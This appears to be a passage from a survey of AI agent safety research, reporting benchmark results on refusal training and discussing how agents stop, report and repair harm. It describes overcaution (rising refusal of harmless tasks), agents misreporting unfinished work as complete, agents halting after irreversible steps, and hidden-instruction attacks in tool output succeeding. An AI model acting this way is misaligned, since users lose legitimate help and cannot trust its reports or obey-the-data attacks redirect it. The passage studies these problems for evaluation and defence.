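Agarwal and colleagues tested three small open models on AgentHarm and on Agent Security Bench, which includes attacks that hide instructions in a tool's output. The first two columns of results come from AgentHarm and the last two from Agent Security Bench. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

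| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe these changes as the method correcting each model's main weakness. For Phi-4, that meant becoming more permissive. It refused far fewer harmless tasks, but it also refused fewer harmful ones and followed hidden instructions more often. Qwen3 became less permissive on AgentHarm, where it improved by three percentage points on harmful tasks but its over-refusal rose by ten. It also completed many more tasks, mainly because it no longer got stuck in long reasoning.

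The written safety check helped Qwen2.5, which used it on 72% of its turns. The same model refused only 59% of harmful tasks, instead of 87%, when the team trained it with the refusal tool but without the check. Qwen3 wrote a check on just 0.1% of turns, so its results must come from other parts of the training. Comparing trajectories also helped Qwen2.5, which refused 79% of harmful tasks when it was trained with a judge that scored each trajectory separately.

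The team also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same structure and refusal tool without training them. Their refusal rates on harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% and 91%, but they also refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, up from zero. Before the change, the models probably helped less with harmful tasks than a refusal rate of zero suggests. GPT-5 had scored only 0.11 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can't have been completing most of the harmful tasks.

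### What stopping should involve

When an agent ends a run, everything it has already done stays in place. If it has canceled a flight and then refuses to book the replacement, the traveler has no flight. Refusing the second step may still be right, for example if the only available booking breaks the traveler's instructions, but by then stopping also does harm. Liu and colleagues propose checking that a suitable flight is available before canceling the old one. More generally, an agent can start with the steps that only gather information and leave those it cannot undo until last.

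An agent that meets one forbidden step may not need to abandon the whole task. Under the evaluation instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), stopping counts as safe only if the agent has identified the correct reason and no permitted step remains. Otherwise, the agent should finish the steps that are still safe, refuse the one that conflicts with the rules and report the conflict. This suits an honest request with one bad step, but if the purpose of the task is malicious, finishing the harmless-looking steps could still help the user do harm.

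Reporting matters because the user has to know what has changed. An agent that stops without saying so may leave a half-finished job that looks complete, and an agent's own account is not always reliable. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 717 final summaries clearly stated that the work was complete, but in 32% of those cases the agent had not reached all the required outcomes. A log of the tool calls that ran would be a safer basis for a report.

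Undoing the damage is a separate skill. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) distinguishes rollback, which resets the whole environment to an earlier state, from recovery, in which the agent itself restores an intact state and resumes the task. Rollback is often impossible outside a test. An agent that overwrote files while tidying a folder has to find out what it overwrote and whether copies exist, and each repair can also go wrong.

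People also disagree about what a good repair looks like. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that their preferences vary with the situation. The paper introduces BackBench, a set of 50 scenarios in which harm has already occurred, such as exposed personal data, lost files or a malicious program. Agents recovered better with a reward model trained on these preferences than with a fixed list of criteria.

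Asking the user is often better than stopping or guessing. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. In *Designing for Doubt* (2026), Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint before each tool call. It blocks the call if the instructions are incomplete, or if the agent has not verified something it relies on or lacks the authority to act. The agent then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the task to a person.

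Many benchmarks discourage such caution because they score only the final result. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up. An agent that pauses to ask may run out of turns and get nothing.

Some benchmarks score part of the harm from stopping halfway. In Liu and colleagues' test, an agent that cancels a traveler's flight and then declines to continue fails because it has already taken a critical action. It gets the same mark whether the traveler can rebook in a minute or is stranded overnight. BackBench measures how well an agent repairs damage, but its scenarios begin after the harm has occurred, so it does not test whether the agent should have stopped earlier.
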